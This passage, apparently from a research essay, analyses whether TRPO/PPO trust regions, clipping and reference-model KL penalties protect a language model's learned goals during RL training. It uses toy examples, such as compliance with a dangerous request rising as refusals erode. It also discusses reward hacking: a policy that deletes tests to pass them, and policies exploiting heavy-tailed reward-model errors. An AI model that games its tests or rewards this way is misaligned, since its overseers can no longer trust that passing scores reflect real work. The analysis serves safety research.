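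Here $\varepsilon'$ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. The proof uses the fact that the old policy always satisfies the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy within the limit has a gain of at least zero. Only the surrogate's error can then make the return fall. (Achiam and colleagues take the KL in the opposite order from TRPO. Total variation is the same in both orders, so the argument works for either.)

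With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon'=1$, the formula allows the return to fall by 1,400. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. It becomes informative only when $\varepsilon'$ is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm therefore replaces guaranteed improvement with a limit on how far the return can fall, and at common settings that limit may rule out nothing. There is good evidence that TRPO works, but it comes from experiments, where the return usually rises steadily, rather than from the theorem.

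### What PPO's clipping does

Computing TRPO's step is complicated, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted something that works with ordinary gradient steps. PPO gathers a batch of data with the old policy and then takes several steps on that batch. For each recorded action it computes the ratio $r$ of the action's new probability to its old one. It then maximises the average of

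$$\min\big(rA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. The paper suggests $c=0.2$, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2.

When an action turns out better than usual, $A$ is positive. While the action's ratio is inside the band, the objective is $rA$, and training makes the action more probable. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the objective stays at $1.2A$, so the action no longer contributes to the gradient. If the ratio has fallen below 0.8, the minimum is again $rA$, and training raises the probability again.

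If an action has a negative advantage, training lowers its probability but stops lowering it once the ratio of new to old probability falls below 0.8. There is no such cutoff above 1.2, so training still lowers the probability of an action that has become much more likely.

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Pushes the ratio up | Pushes the ratio up | No push |
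| Negative advantage | No push | Pushes the ratio down | Pushes the ratio down |

In the two cells with no push, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio further out but does not prevent it from moving. Every ratio starts at exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, and a large step can carry a ratio well outside the band. Other examples can then push it further because they share the same weights. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in the direction that the clipped example would have pushed, and they also observed it in practice. Their remedy reverses the slope outside the band so that training pulls the ratio back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) applies a similar principle to language models, but its corrective slope depends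 on divergence instead of the ratio.

Even keeping the ratio inside the band doesn't limit the KL divergence. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that action's probability at 0.5 and change the other two to 0.5 and 0. The ratio for the sampled action is still 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite, because the new policy never takes an action the old one took 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions.

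The band also allows much larger changes in probability for common actions than for rare ones. In the example of the dangerous request, if the batch contains a refusal with a negative advantage, the probability of refusing can fall from 0.99 to 0.792 before clipping takes effect. This raises compliance from 1% to about 21%, a change with a KL divergence of 0.19, or 19 times TRPO's usual limit. But if the batch contains a compliant answer with a positive advantage, clipping takes effect once the probability of complying reaches 1.2%. Qi and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that total variation is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's actions. PPO checks $|r-1|$ for one sampled action at a time, which gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

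Schulman and colleagues describe PPO's clipped objective as a pessimistic bound, but it bounds the unclipped surrogate, not the return. The survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that without a KL term the objective is not generally a lower bound on the return, so the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies.

PPO is popular because of its experimental results. One comparison used seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The surrogate objective averaged $-0.39$ with no clipping or penalty, 0.82 with a clipping band of 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty.

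### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that an update will not reduce the return if the advantages are exact, the full penalty is applied to the worst-state KL, and the optimiser finds the best policy for the penalised objective. TRPO and PPO satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Achiam shows that errors in the estimated advantages can be tolerated, but only if the penalty increases with the size of the error.

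Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the return under the reward used in that update. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound for language models that train on problems with checkable answers. In that version, the expected score from an automatic verifier can't fall. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the guarantee also covers the reward for those answers. When developers replace the reward, the guarantee starts again with the new one and no longer protects the return under the old one.

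Nothing in the bound or the constraint refers to a goal that the policy had before. Imagine an agent that can pursue either of two outcomes, with training that used to reward the first and now rewards only the second. Its return is now the probability that it pursues the second. If this probability never falls, the probability that it pursues the first never rises. A guarantee of steady improvement at the new goal is then also a guarantee that the agent won't recover the old one. (The theorem doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the new goal completely, since improvement can stall.)

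A trust region slows the loss of the old goal. If the average KL over whole answers is at most 0.01, one update can change the frequency of any behaviour on the training prompts by at most about 7 percentage points, including behaviours the developers care about but the reward ignores. This limit applies to each update separately, so ten updates could change the frequency by up to about 70 points. Clipping would also allow large cumulative changes, even if every ratio stayed inside the band. A policy that multiplies its chance of complying by 1.2 at each update goes from 1% to over 50% in 22 updates.

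Achiam and colleagues show what it takes to protect something other than the reward. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization, adds a separate cost with its own limit $d$, and allows only updates that keep the estimated total cost below $d$. They prove that the actual cost after an update is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon'$ for the cost. The trust region keeps the estimates accurate enough to be useful, while the explicit cost determines what the method protects.

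The paper "Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower area, with a cost for leaving it. TRPO, which had no information about the area, learned to break the limit, although each of its updates stayed in a trust region. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward was much harder to get right. For a four-legged robot, a multiple of 1 led to very large costs, while with a multiple of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

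To protect a learned goal in this way, developers would need a cost function that increases when the policy loses that goal. They can easily measure whether an agent leaves a marked area, but the CoinRun agent shows how hard it can be to tell which goal a policy has.

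## What a limit on the learner's own speed can and cannot change

Without an explicit penalty for losing a goal, a trust region can protect the goal only by slowing the policy down. The results on rate-induced tipping concern the speed of the outside input, which moves the landscape. The ball stays in its valley if it can move faster than the valley does, so slowing the input helps it stay. TRPO and PPO instead slow the policy, which corresponds to the ball, so on the most direct reading of the analogy they make rate-induced tipping more likely.

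### A capped ball loses its valley sooner

Take again the system $dx/dt=(x+L)^2-1$, which tips when $L$ keeps rising faster than 1. Now cap the ball's speed at some value $s$ below 1. (This example is an illustration, as are the Gaussian policy and the double well further on. None of them comes from a published experiment.) With $y=x+L$ as before and $L$ rising at speed $r$, the ball's motion between the valley bottom and the ridge is

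$$\frac{dy}{dt}=r+\max(y^2-1,\,-s).$$

The cap lowers the critical rate from 1 to $s$. If $r$ is below $s$, the two terms still cancel at $y=-\sqrt{1-r}$, and the ball settles where it would without the cap. If $r$ is above $s$, $dy/dt$ is at least $r-s$ everywhere, so the ball eventually crosses the ridge.

Suppose the ball's speed is capped at 0.5 and $L$ rises at 0.6. An uncapped ball would settle 0.37 behind the valley bottom, but the capped ball crosses the ridge after about 16 units of time. If $L$ rises at 0.49, the cap doesn't change the ball's lag, so the lag can't be used to tell that the limit is close.

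A smaller learning rate has a similar effect. If it multiplies the ball's velocity by $k$, the critical rate becomes $k$ and the lag becomes $1-\sqrt{1-r/k}$. Tracking depends only on the ratio $r/k$, so halving the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the speed of the input.

If $L$ rises by less than 2 in total, the ball is safe even if it can barely move, so the cap doesn't weaken that protection. If the total rise $M$ is above 2, the ball has to travel at least $M-2$ to stay ahead of the ridge. When $L$ rises at a constant speed, the ball can do this only if that speed is below $sM/(M-2)$, where $s$ is the cap. For $s = 0.1$ and $M = 3$, the limit is 0.3, compared with about 2.2 for an uncapped ball.

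Ding, Lavaei and Arcak (2019) study a closely related case in *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima*. They solve a sequence of slowly changing optimization problems and penalise each solution for its squared distance from the previous one, with a weight $\alpha$. As the time between problems shrinks, the solution follows $dx/dt=-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(x,t)$, so a heavier penalty makes it move more slowly.

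Their example is a landscape with a poor minimum at $-2$, a ridge at $-1$ and a better minimum at $1$. The whole landscape slides back and forth by $b\sin t$, so its top speed is $b$. Neither minimum disappears. We can explain their simulation results by comparing speeds. Between the ridge and the poor minimum, the slope is never steeper than 0.63, so $x$ can move back towards that minimum at a speed of at most $0.63/\alpha$. On the other side of the ridge the slope reaches 2.11, so $x$ can move towards the better minimum at up to $2.11/\alpha$.

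| $\alpha$ | Landscape's top speed | Fastest return to the poor minimum | Fastest return to the better minimum | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.3 | 21 | Stays with the poor minimum |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.1 | 7.0 | Ends up with the better minimum |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Follows neither |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 21 | Ends up with the better minimum |

When the landscape's top speed is 5, the follower stays in its original minimum under the lightest penalty and leaves it under the two heavier ones. Ding and colleagues consider the escape good because their follower starts in the worse of the two minima. If a policy started with a goal that its developers wanted to keep, the same mechanism would do harm.

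### A Gaussian policy that falls behind

The same thing can happen with a KL limit. Consider a policy that picks a number, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a fixed spread $\sigma=0.2$. The KL divergence between two such policies is $(\Delta\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between their means. With a KL budget of $\delta=0.01$, the mean can move by at most

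$$\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}=0.2\times\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.028$$

in one update. If the best angle moves by 0.05 per update, the policy falls behind by about another 0.022 each time, even if every update goes in the right direction and uses the whole budget. To keep up, it would need a budget of at least 0.031.

A growing lag can make the policy lose its goal if the reward has a second peak. Suppose a low point in the reward trails 1 unit behind the moving target, with another peak beyond it. A policy that starts at the target falls behind the low point after 47 updates, and the gradient then leads it to the other peak. This is rate-induced tipping, because both peaks exist throughout. A policy with a larger budget would have avoided it.

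The speed limit also tightens as the policy becomes more certain, because it is proportional to the spread, $\sigma$. At a spread of 0.05, the largest move is 0.007. In *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and Wen (2019) observe that the mean of a Gaussian policy tends to jump towards the best action seen so far while the spread drops unexpectedly. They update the mean and the spread separately to slow this drop.

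Zhao and colleagues' algorithm changes the KL limit during training. After an update, it raises the limit if the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is high enough. This might let a policy that trails a steadily moving target speed up, although they designed the rule for a fixed reward.

Moving slowly does help when the outside change is temporary. Suppose a bug moves the target far away for ten updates before somebody fixes it. The Gaussian policy can move by at most 0.28 in that time. If it is still on the original side of the low point, it will return to its old peak. A faster policy might have reached the faulty target and then settled at a different peak once the old reward was back. But the disturbance has to be short, because the distance the policy can cover grows with every update.

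### Faster targets call for larger steps

Online-learning theory studies how quickly a learner should move when the best choice keeps changing. In each round the learner makes a choice and then finds out its loss. Dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison sequence of choices that can change from round to round, such as the best choice for each round. The path length $P_T$ is the total distance this sequence travels over $T$ rounds.

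For gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, give the bound

$$\text{dynamic regret}\;\le\;\frac{7D^2}{4\eta}+\frac{D\,P_T}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,T G^2}{2},$$

where $D$ is the width of the set of allowed choices and $G$ is the steepest possible slope. A larger step reduces the first two terms, because the learner reaches the target sooner and follows it more closely. It increases the last term, because the learner overreacts to individual losses. The best compromise is

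$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{7D^2+4D\,P_T}{2TG^2}},$$

which grows as the target travels further.

With $D=G=1$ and 10,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.019 if the target never moves and about 0.14 if it travels a total distance of 100. Using the smaller step for the moving target would raise the bound from about 1,430 to about 5,530.

A learner rarely knows in advance how far the target will move, so Zhang and colleagues run several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before, and give more weight to the copies with lower losses. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds to bring the bound down to the best order any algorithm can achieve.

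Mirror descent extends this theory to other measures of distance. At each step it maximises an estimate of the gain minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. The penalty can be a KL divergence. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a step size for mirror descent that also increases with the path length.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, apply mirror descent to policies, with a KL penalty of weight $1/\alpha$ that pulls each update towards the previous policy. They set $\alpha$ according to the total change in the optimal policy between episodes. Over the middle range covered by their theorem, $\alpha$ grows roughly with the cube root of that total, so the recommended KL weight roughly halves if the optimal policy moves eight times as much.

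In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) study an agent that "chases a moving target" because both the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions change over time. The step size that minimises their regret bound grows with the square root of the total change, so it doubles when the total change quadruples.

Both of these policy algorithms also reset the policy at regular intervals so that it chooses every action equally often. This helps the agent adapt, but it erases everything the policy has learned, including any goal.

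These theorems measure performance on whatever reward currently applies, so a policy that abandoned its old goal as soon as the reward changed could have very low dynamic regret. The result from Zhang and colleagues also assumes convex losses, which don't have separate local minima for a learner to move between, and the policy theorems assume a finite table of states and actions. The theory therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a learner needs larger updates to follow a faster target. Developers who want a policy to ignore a change in the reward have reason to prefer smaller updates.

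### On a fixed landscape, slower training follows the same path

Sometimes the outside change happens all at once and then stops, as when the harmful legal examples were introduced and remained in place. The landscape is then fixed, and a slower learner may or may not end up somewhere different.

Let $x(t)$ be the path of a gradient flow, $dx/dt=-\nabla V(x)$, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. To slow it by a positive factor $k$, define $z(t)=x(kt)$. By the chain rule,

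$$\frac{dz}{dt}=k\,\frac{dx}{dt}(kt)=-k\,\nabla V(z).$$

So $z$ is the slowed flow, and it passes through the same points as $x$ in the same order but reaches the same end later. The slowing factor can vary along the way, so a cap on overall speed doesn't change the path either, as long as the learner doesn't slow down so quickly that it stops short. Ding and colleagues define the basin of a minimum using the continuous flow, for which they note that the step size "is not important anymore".

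The argument still works when a policy generates its own training data, provided that the average update depends only on the current weights. But the limit must scale the update by the same factor in every direction. A rule that limits each weight separately can change the path, and so can PPO's clipping, which removes some examples from the gradient. The path can also change if the policy slows down while something it interacts with, such as a separately trained value estimate, keeps learning at its old speed.

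TRPO's limit, $\delta$, comes closer to scaling each update by a single factor, because it changes only the length of the natural-gradient step, in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$. Cutting $\delta$ to a quarter therefore halves each step and doubles the number of updates needed to move the same distance.

In the example of the dangerous request, compliance passes half after about ten updates at $\delta=0.01$, about 20 at 0.0025 and about 97 at 0.0001. If the developers make up for a smaller $\delta$ with proportionally more updates, they only delay the change of goal. If they stop after ten updates at 0.0001, compliance reaches only about 3%, because the policy has moved a short total distance. Further training on the same reward would remove that protection.

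### When one step crosses the ridge

Real training moves in discrete steps, and a large enough step can land in a different valley. Let

$$V(x)=\frac{(x^2-1)^2}{4},$$

which has valley bottoms at $-1$ and $1$ and a ridge at 0. From $x=2$, the continuous flow always ends at $1$. But the slope at $x=2$ is 6, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 moves by 2.4 and lands at $-0.4$, on the far side of the ridge. From there it rolls down to $-1$.

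With the same step size but each move capped at 0.25, $x$ goes from 2 to 1.75, 1.5, 1.25 and then 1, where it stays. Any cap below 1 keeps $x$ out of the other valley, because the valley bottom is 1 unit from the ridge. A smaller step size can also work without a cap. At 0.3, the first move takes $x$ to 0.2, still to the right of the ridge, and $x$ then goes to $1$. At 0.7, the moves keep growing and $x$ never settles.

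In this example, a limit on the learner's speed does determine where the learner ends up. However, it prevents overshoot, not rate-induced tipping, because there is no outside input and the landscape stays still. The two failures also need opposite remedies, since smaller steps prevent overshoot but leave the learner further behind a moving valley.

The cap sends $x$ to the valley that very slow training would have reached on the current landscape, which may not be the one the developers want. If the desired behaviour were at $-1$, the capped run would have missed it, while the uncapped run would have reached it by luck.

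A single large step can do lasting damage. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a brief spike in the learning rate caused PPO's performance on a simulated running task to collapse permanently. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, had performed similarly beforehand but remained stable after the same kind of spike. PPO's clipping, which doesn't bound the size of a move, evidently didn't prevent the collapse. The experiment measured performance, though, so we can't tell from it whether the policy entered a different basin, acquired a different goal, or simply lost the ability to run.

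### What gradient noise adds

A training program estimates each gradient from a limited sample, so every update includes a random error. This error can carry a policy over a ridge even when the average gradient points back towards the valley. Wieczorek and colleagues list such fast fluctuations as a cause of tipping separate from the level of the input and how fast it changes.

Smaller steps reduce the effect of noise even if the learner takes proportionally more of them. Halving the step size halves the random error in each step. The learner then needs twice as many steps to cover the same path, but the errors partly cancel, so the variance of their sum is half what it was.

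The effect on rare escapes is much larger. In the double well, the ridge is only 0.25 higher than the valley bottoms. If the error in each gradient has a standard deviation of 1, Kramers' formula predicts that the learner will take an average of roughly 6,600 updates to cross the ridge at a step size of 0.1, and roughly 2 million at 0.05. These numbers are approximate, especially the first, but they suggest that smaller steps can do more than cause delay. They can greatly reduce how often the learner leaves a valley by accident, though they do little to prevent a change that the average gradient favours.

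At the bottom of a valley, the true gradient is zero, so the estimate is almost entirely noise. TRPO still scales that estimate to use its whole fixed KL budget, $\delta$, so the Gaussian policy would move by 0.028. Reducing $\delta$ shortens the step, while collecting more data only improves its direction when the policy is away from the bottom. The algorithm by Zhao and colleagues accounts for sampling error both in accepting or rejecting an update and in limiting the size of the next one.

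Ding and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the noise in stochastic gradient descent effectively smooths the loss, which helps the learner escape sharp minima. If a desirable goal happened to lie at a sharp minimum, the same noise could move the learner away from it.

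## Theory of reference-model penalties: a restoring force, not a rate limit

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model changes where a policy ends up, whereas TRPO and PPO restrain how far it moves in each update. The penalty acts like a spring tied to the reference. The reward pulls the policy away, the penalty pulls it back, and the policy settles where the two balance. Developers set the strength of the penalty with a coefficient, $\beta$.

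### Where the policy settles

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{ref}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of output $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that output. Training looks for the policy $q$ that maximises

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{ref}).$$

To find it, define a new distribution that multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

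$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. If one substitutes this into $J(q)$, the reference cancels out and leaves

$$J(q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

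Suppose the reference model produces an old behaviour with probability 0.99 and a new one with probability 0.01, and the new one earns 1 more unit of reward. The formula multiplies the odds of the new behaviour by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Final share of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.22 | 94 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The old behaviour is nearly intact at $\beta=0.5$ and almost gone at $\beta=0.1$. How far the policy shifts depends on the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the final policy as halving $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as only opposing a pressure that comes from maximising expected reward, which is why developers have to tune it carefully.

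Rarity in the reference model gives less protection than one might expect, because halving $\beta$ offsets a roughly ten-thousand-fold drop in a behaviour's starting share. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ must be for one strategy to take nearly all the probability. For a new behaviour to rise from a 1% share to 99%, the ratio must be at least 9.2, so with a reward gap of 1, $\beta$ can be at most 0.109. If the behaviour starts at one in a million, the ratio must be at least 18.4, and $\beta$ can be at most about 0.054.

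*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every action the reference might take, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few actions. When $\beta$ is small, this conclusion holds only in a very weak sense. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, calculate that with $\beta=0.001$ and a reward gap of 1, the odds change by a factor of about $2\times10^{434}$, so the old behaviour would keep a positive probability but would never be seen in practice.

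### Why the penalty doesn't limit speed

Let $p$ be the current probability of the new behaviour, $\theta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and $\theta_{ref}$ the log-odds under the reference. The slope of the objective is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\big[1-\beta(\theta-\theta_{ref})\big].$$

The 1 inside the brackets is the push from the reward, and $\beta(\theta-\theta_{ref})$ is the pull from the penalty. They balance when the log-odds are $1/\beta$ above their reference value. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how quickly the policy reaches that point but not where the point is.

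At the start of training, $\theta=\theta_{ref}$, so the pull is zero however large $\beta$ is. The policy therefore first moves as fast as it would with no penalty. A rate limit would restrain these first steps as much as later ones.

A stronger penalty can even bring training to its end sooner. With the natural gradient, the factor $p(1-p)$ drops out, and for a learning rate $k$ the solution is

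$$\theta(t)=\theta_{ref}+\frac{1}{\beta}\big(1-e^{-k\beta t}\big).$$

The policy covers half the distance to its resting point in time $1.4/k$ when $\beta=0.5$ and $6.9/k$ when $\beta=0.1$. It settles faster under the stronger penalty because that penalty allows less movement.

Jia and colleagues also note that the formula describes an ideal target, not how quickly training reaches it. They trained Qwen3-8B with three ratios of reward gap to $\beta$, and the runs with higher ratios reached their plateaus earlier. But they never changed $\beta$ without also changing the size of the reward, which can affect the size of the updates, so the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty determined how quickly the runs plateaued.

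In the earlier example of the dangerous request, repeated trust-region updates carried the model past 50% compliance because nothing pulled it back. With the same reward gap of 1, a penalty with $\beta=0.5$ would hold compliance at about 7% however long training continued, provided the steps were small enough for it to converge. If the developers then removed the reward but kept training with the penalty, the model would go back to refusing 99 times in 100. A trust region would not return the model to its original policy, because it only limits how far each update moves from the current one.

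### When there can be more than one resting point

For a single choice among outputs, the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the penalized objective is strictly concave and has only one peak. If the reward changes over time, the peak moves, and a slow policy falls behind but catches up once the reward settles. In this setting there is no second attractor, so rate-induced tipping can't permanently keep the policy from returning to the peak.

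A second attractor has to come from something the simple picture leaves out, such as a network that can't represent every policy, a task with several steps, or limited exploration.

The first two can combine. As an illustration, not a published experiment, suppose an agent makes the same choice twice and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the new behaviour both times. Its network can't tell the two occasions apart, so it uses the same probability $p$ for each. The objective is now $p^2$ minus twice the penalty for one choice. With $\beta=0.12$ and the same reference as before, the objective has local maxima at $p=1.1\%$ and $p=97\%$, where the agent can settle, and a local minimum between them at 60%.

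Starting from the reference, the agent stays at about 1%. But if a bug multiplies the reward by ten for long enough to carry it past 60%, it will settle at 97% after somebody fixes the bug. The reference hasn't moved and the penalty is still in force. The objective is actually slightly lower at 97% than at 1.1%, but every small step back towards the old behaviour makes it worse. A fixed reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will return. (A network that could choose the pair of actions freely would have only one resting point.)

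*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another consequence of a limited network. When each output is either valid or invalid, the ideal policy as $\beta$ shrinks is the reference with its invalid outputs filtered out, which keeps all the variety of the valid ones. Suppose a network can't represent this policy, but can represent one that is valid 95% of the time at a divergence of 0.5, and another that repeats a handful of outputs and is valid 99% of the time at a divergence of 3. The second scores higher once $\beta$ is below $0.04/2.5=0.016$, so a weak penalty favours a policy that has lost most of the reference's variety. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

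Limited exploration can keep a policy from reaching its best value even when there is only one peak. If the new behaviour has a probability of 1%, a batch of 100 answers misses it 37% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, a training run that samples 100 answers per update would usually need thousands of updates to produce it once. The old behaviour then survives because the new one hasn't appeared in the samples, and it could lose that protection abruptly when the new one does appear.

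### What happens when the reference moves

The KL penalty limits the total distance the policy can move only while the reference model stays fixed. Suppose developers train to convergence at $\beta=0.5$, make the resulting policy the new reference, and repeat.

| Rounds completed | Share of the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 97% |

Each round multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, so $n$ rounds at $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/n$. After three rounds the divergence from the original reference is 3.2, although no single round moved the policy by more than 0.42. If the developers then stop rewarding the new behaviour, the penalty holds the policy at 80% instead of returning it to 1%.

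Frequent resets turn the penalty into a rate limit. The log-odds can rise by $1/\beta$ between resets, with no limit on the total. The policy algorithm of Fei and colleagues is an example, because it penalises each update for its distance from the previous policy.

The pull toward a fixed reference preserves old behaviour, but it also hinders a model that still has a lot to learn. In their work on mathematical reasoning, Jia and colleagues favour dropping the reference because it permanently ties the policy to a static starting point. They rely on clipping to restrain each update.

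### The case that closeness protects goals

The closed form gives some reason for optimism, because the best policy only reweights outputs that the reference could already have produced. Suppose a model has to get a failing program to pass its tests, and the reference nearly always repairs the code and hardly ever deletes the tests. Deleting the tests then has to earn much more reward than repairing the code before it becomes common. Ordinary policy-gradient training is also reassuring, since it mostly raises the probability of actions the policy has already tried. A planner that searched every possible action for the highest score would be more likely to find something bizarre.

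Developers could build on this by starting from a policy they know to be safe and allowing only a small KL divergence from it. As they gained experience, they could allow more divergence, much as they might reduce supervision step by step. Each new policy would then be fairly similar to one that people had already observed in use.

This plan should work well against random errors, but training selects the highest-scoring policy within the allowance. Every safe policy may have a dangerous one close to it, because a policy can be dangerous in only a small part of its behavior, such as its answers to rare dangerous requests.

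A KL penalty also restrains wording more tightly than plans. Suppose the reference model deletes the tests in 1% of its answers. A policy that always deletes them, and otherwise writes as the reference does in those cases, has a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$, whether the answer is 50 tokens long or 5,000. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token has a divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens, so it is penalized more than twice as much. The penalty depends on how rare a plan is in the reference, not on how much the plan matters.

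Small changes in an agent's actions can also lead to very different outcomes. In the forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader cites work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who give the example of a car on a cliff road. Making a sharp turn only slightly more likely can be disastrous, so a penalty on changes in actions has to be very heavy to keep the car safe. Laidlaw and colleagues instead propose penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches.

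### When a few outputs get enormous rewards by mistake

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze KL penalties when the reward is wrong. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty still works depends on how often the reference model produces outputs with extreme errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $u$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tu}$ with $t>0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any reward target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the reference, however small, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying within the limit. They extend the result to language models by assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text.

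Their construction raises the total probability of outputs with reward above some level $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The table shows this for $c=10$ with two reference models. Under one, the reward exceeds $u$ with probability $u^{-3}$, and under the other, with probability $e^{-u}$.

| Reward level $t$ | New frequency of exceeding it | KL with the tail $u^{-3}$ | KL with the tail $e^{-u}$ |
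|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets the same increase in average reward with almost no divergence, while with the light tail the divergence stays near 10. In the heavy-tailed case $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the closed form does not exist, and the objective has no maximum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) lists a finite $Z$ among the conditions for the closed form.

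If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, a tiny divergence also means that its average hardly changes. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy does no more good than the reference, which is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

Their theorem for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value is more encouraging. If the true value has no upper limit, its average under the best policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. This assumes the best policy exists. With the tail $e^{-u}$, it stops existing once $\beta$ falls to 1, because $Z$ becomes infinite. For an example where it does exist, let the true value $V$ and the error $X$ be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. At $\beta=0.5$ the best policy raises the average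 of $V$ by 2 and the average of $X$ by 8, so the outputs get better even though most of the improvement in the score is error.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. It isn't enough for the error to average zero at every true value. They construct a case that meets this condition, but in which the error varies only where the true value lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly finds large errors in that range, so the true value stays modest.

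Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found nothing that would make the construction work. Using the best one in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence about two fairly small models, but they couldn't search every possible text. They expect heavy tails to be more of a risk in open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes, such as trading for profit.

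A bounded reward removes the problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to training that scores each answer as right or wrong. One disadvantage of bounding is that a trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

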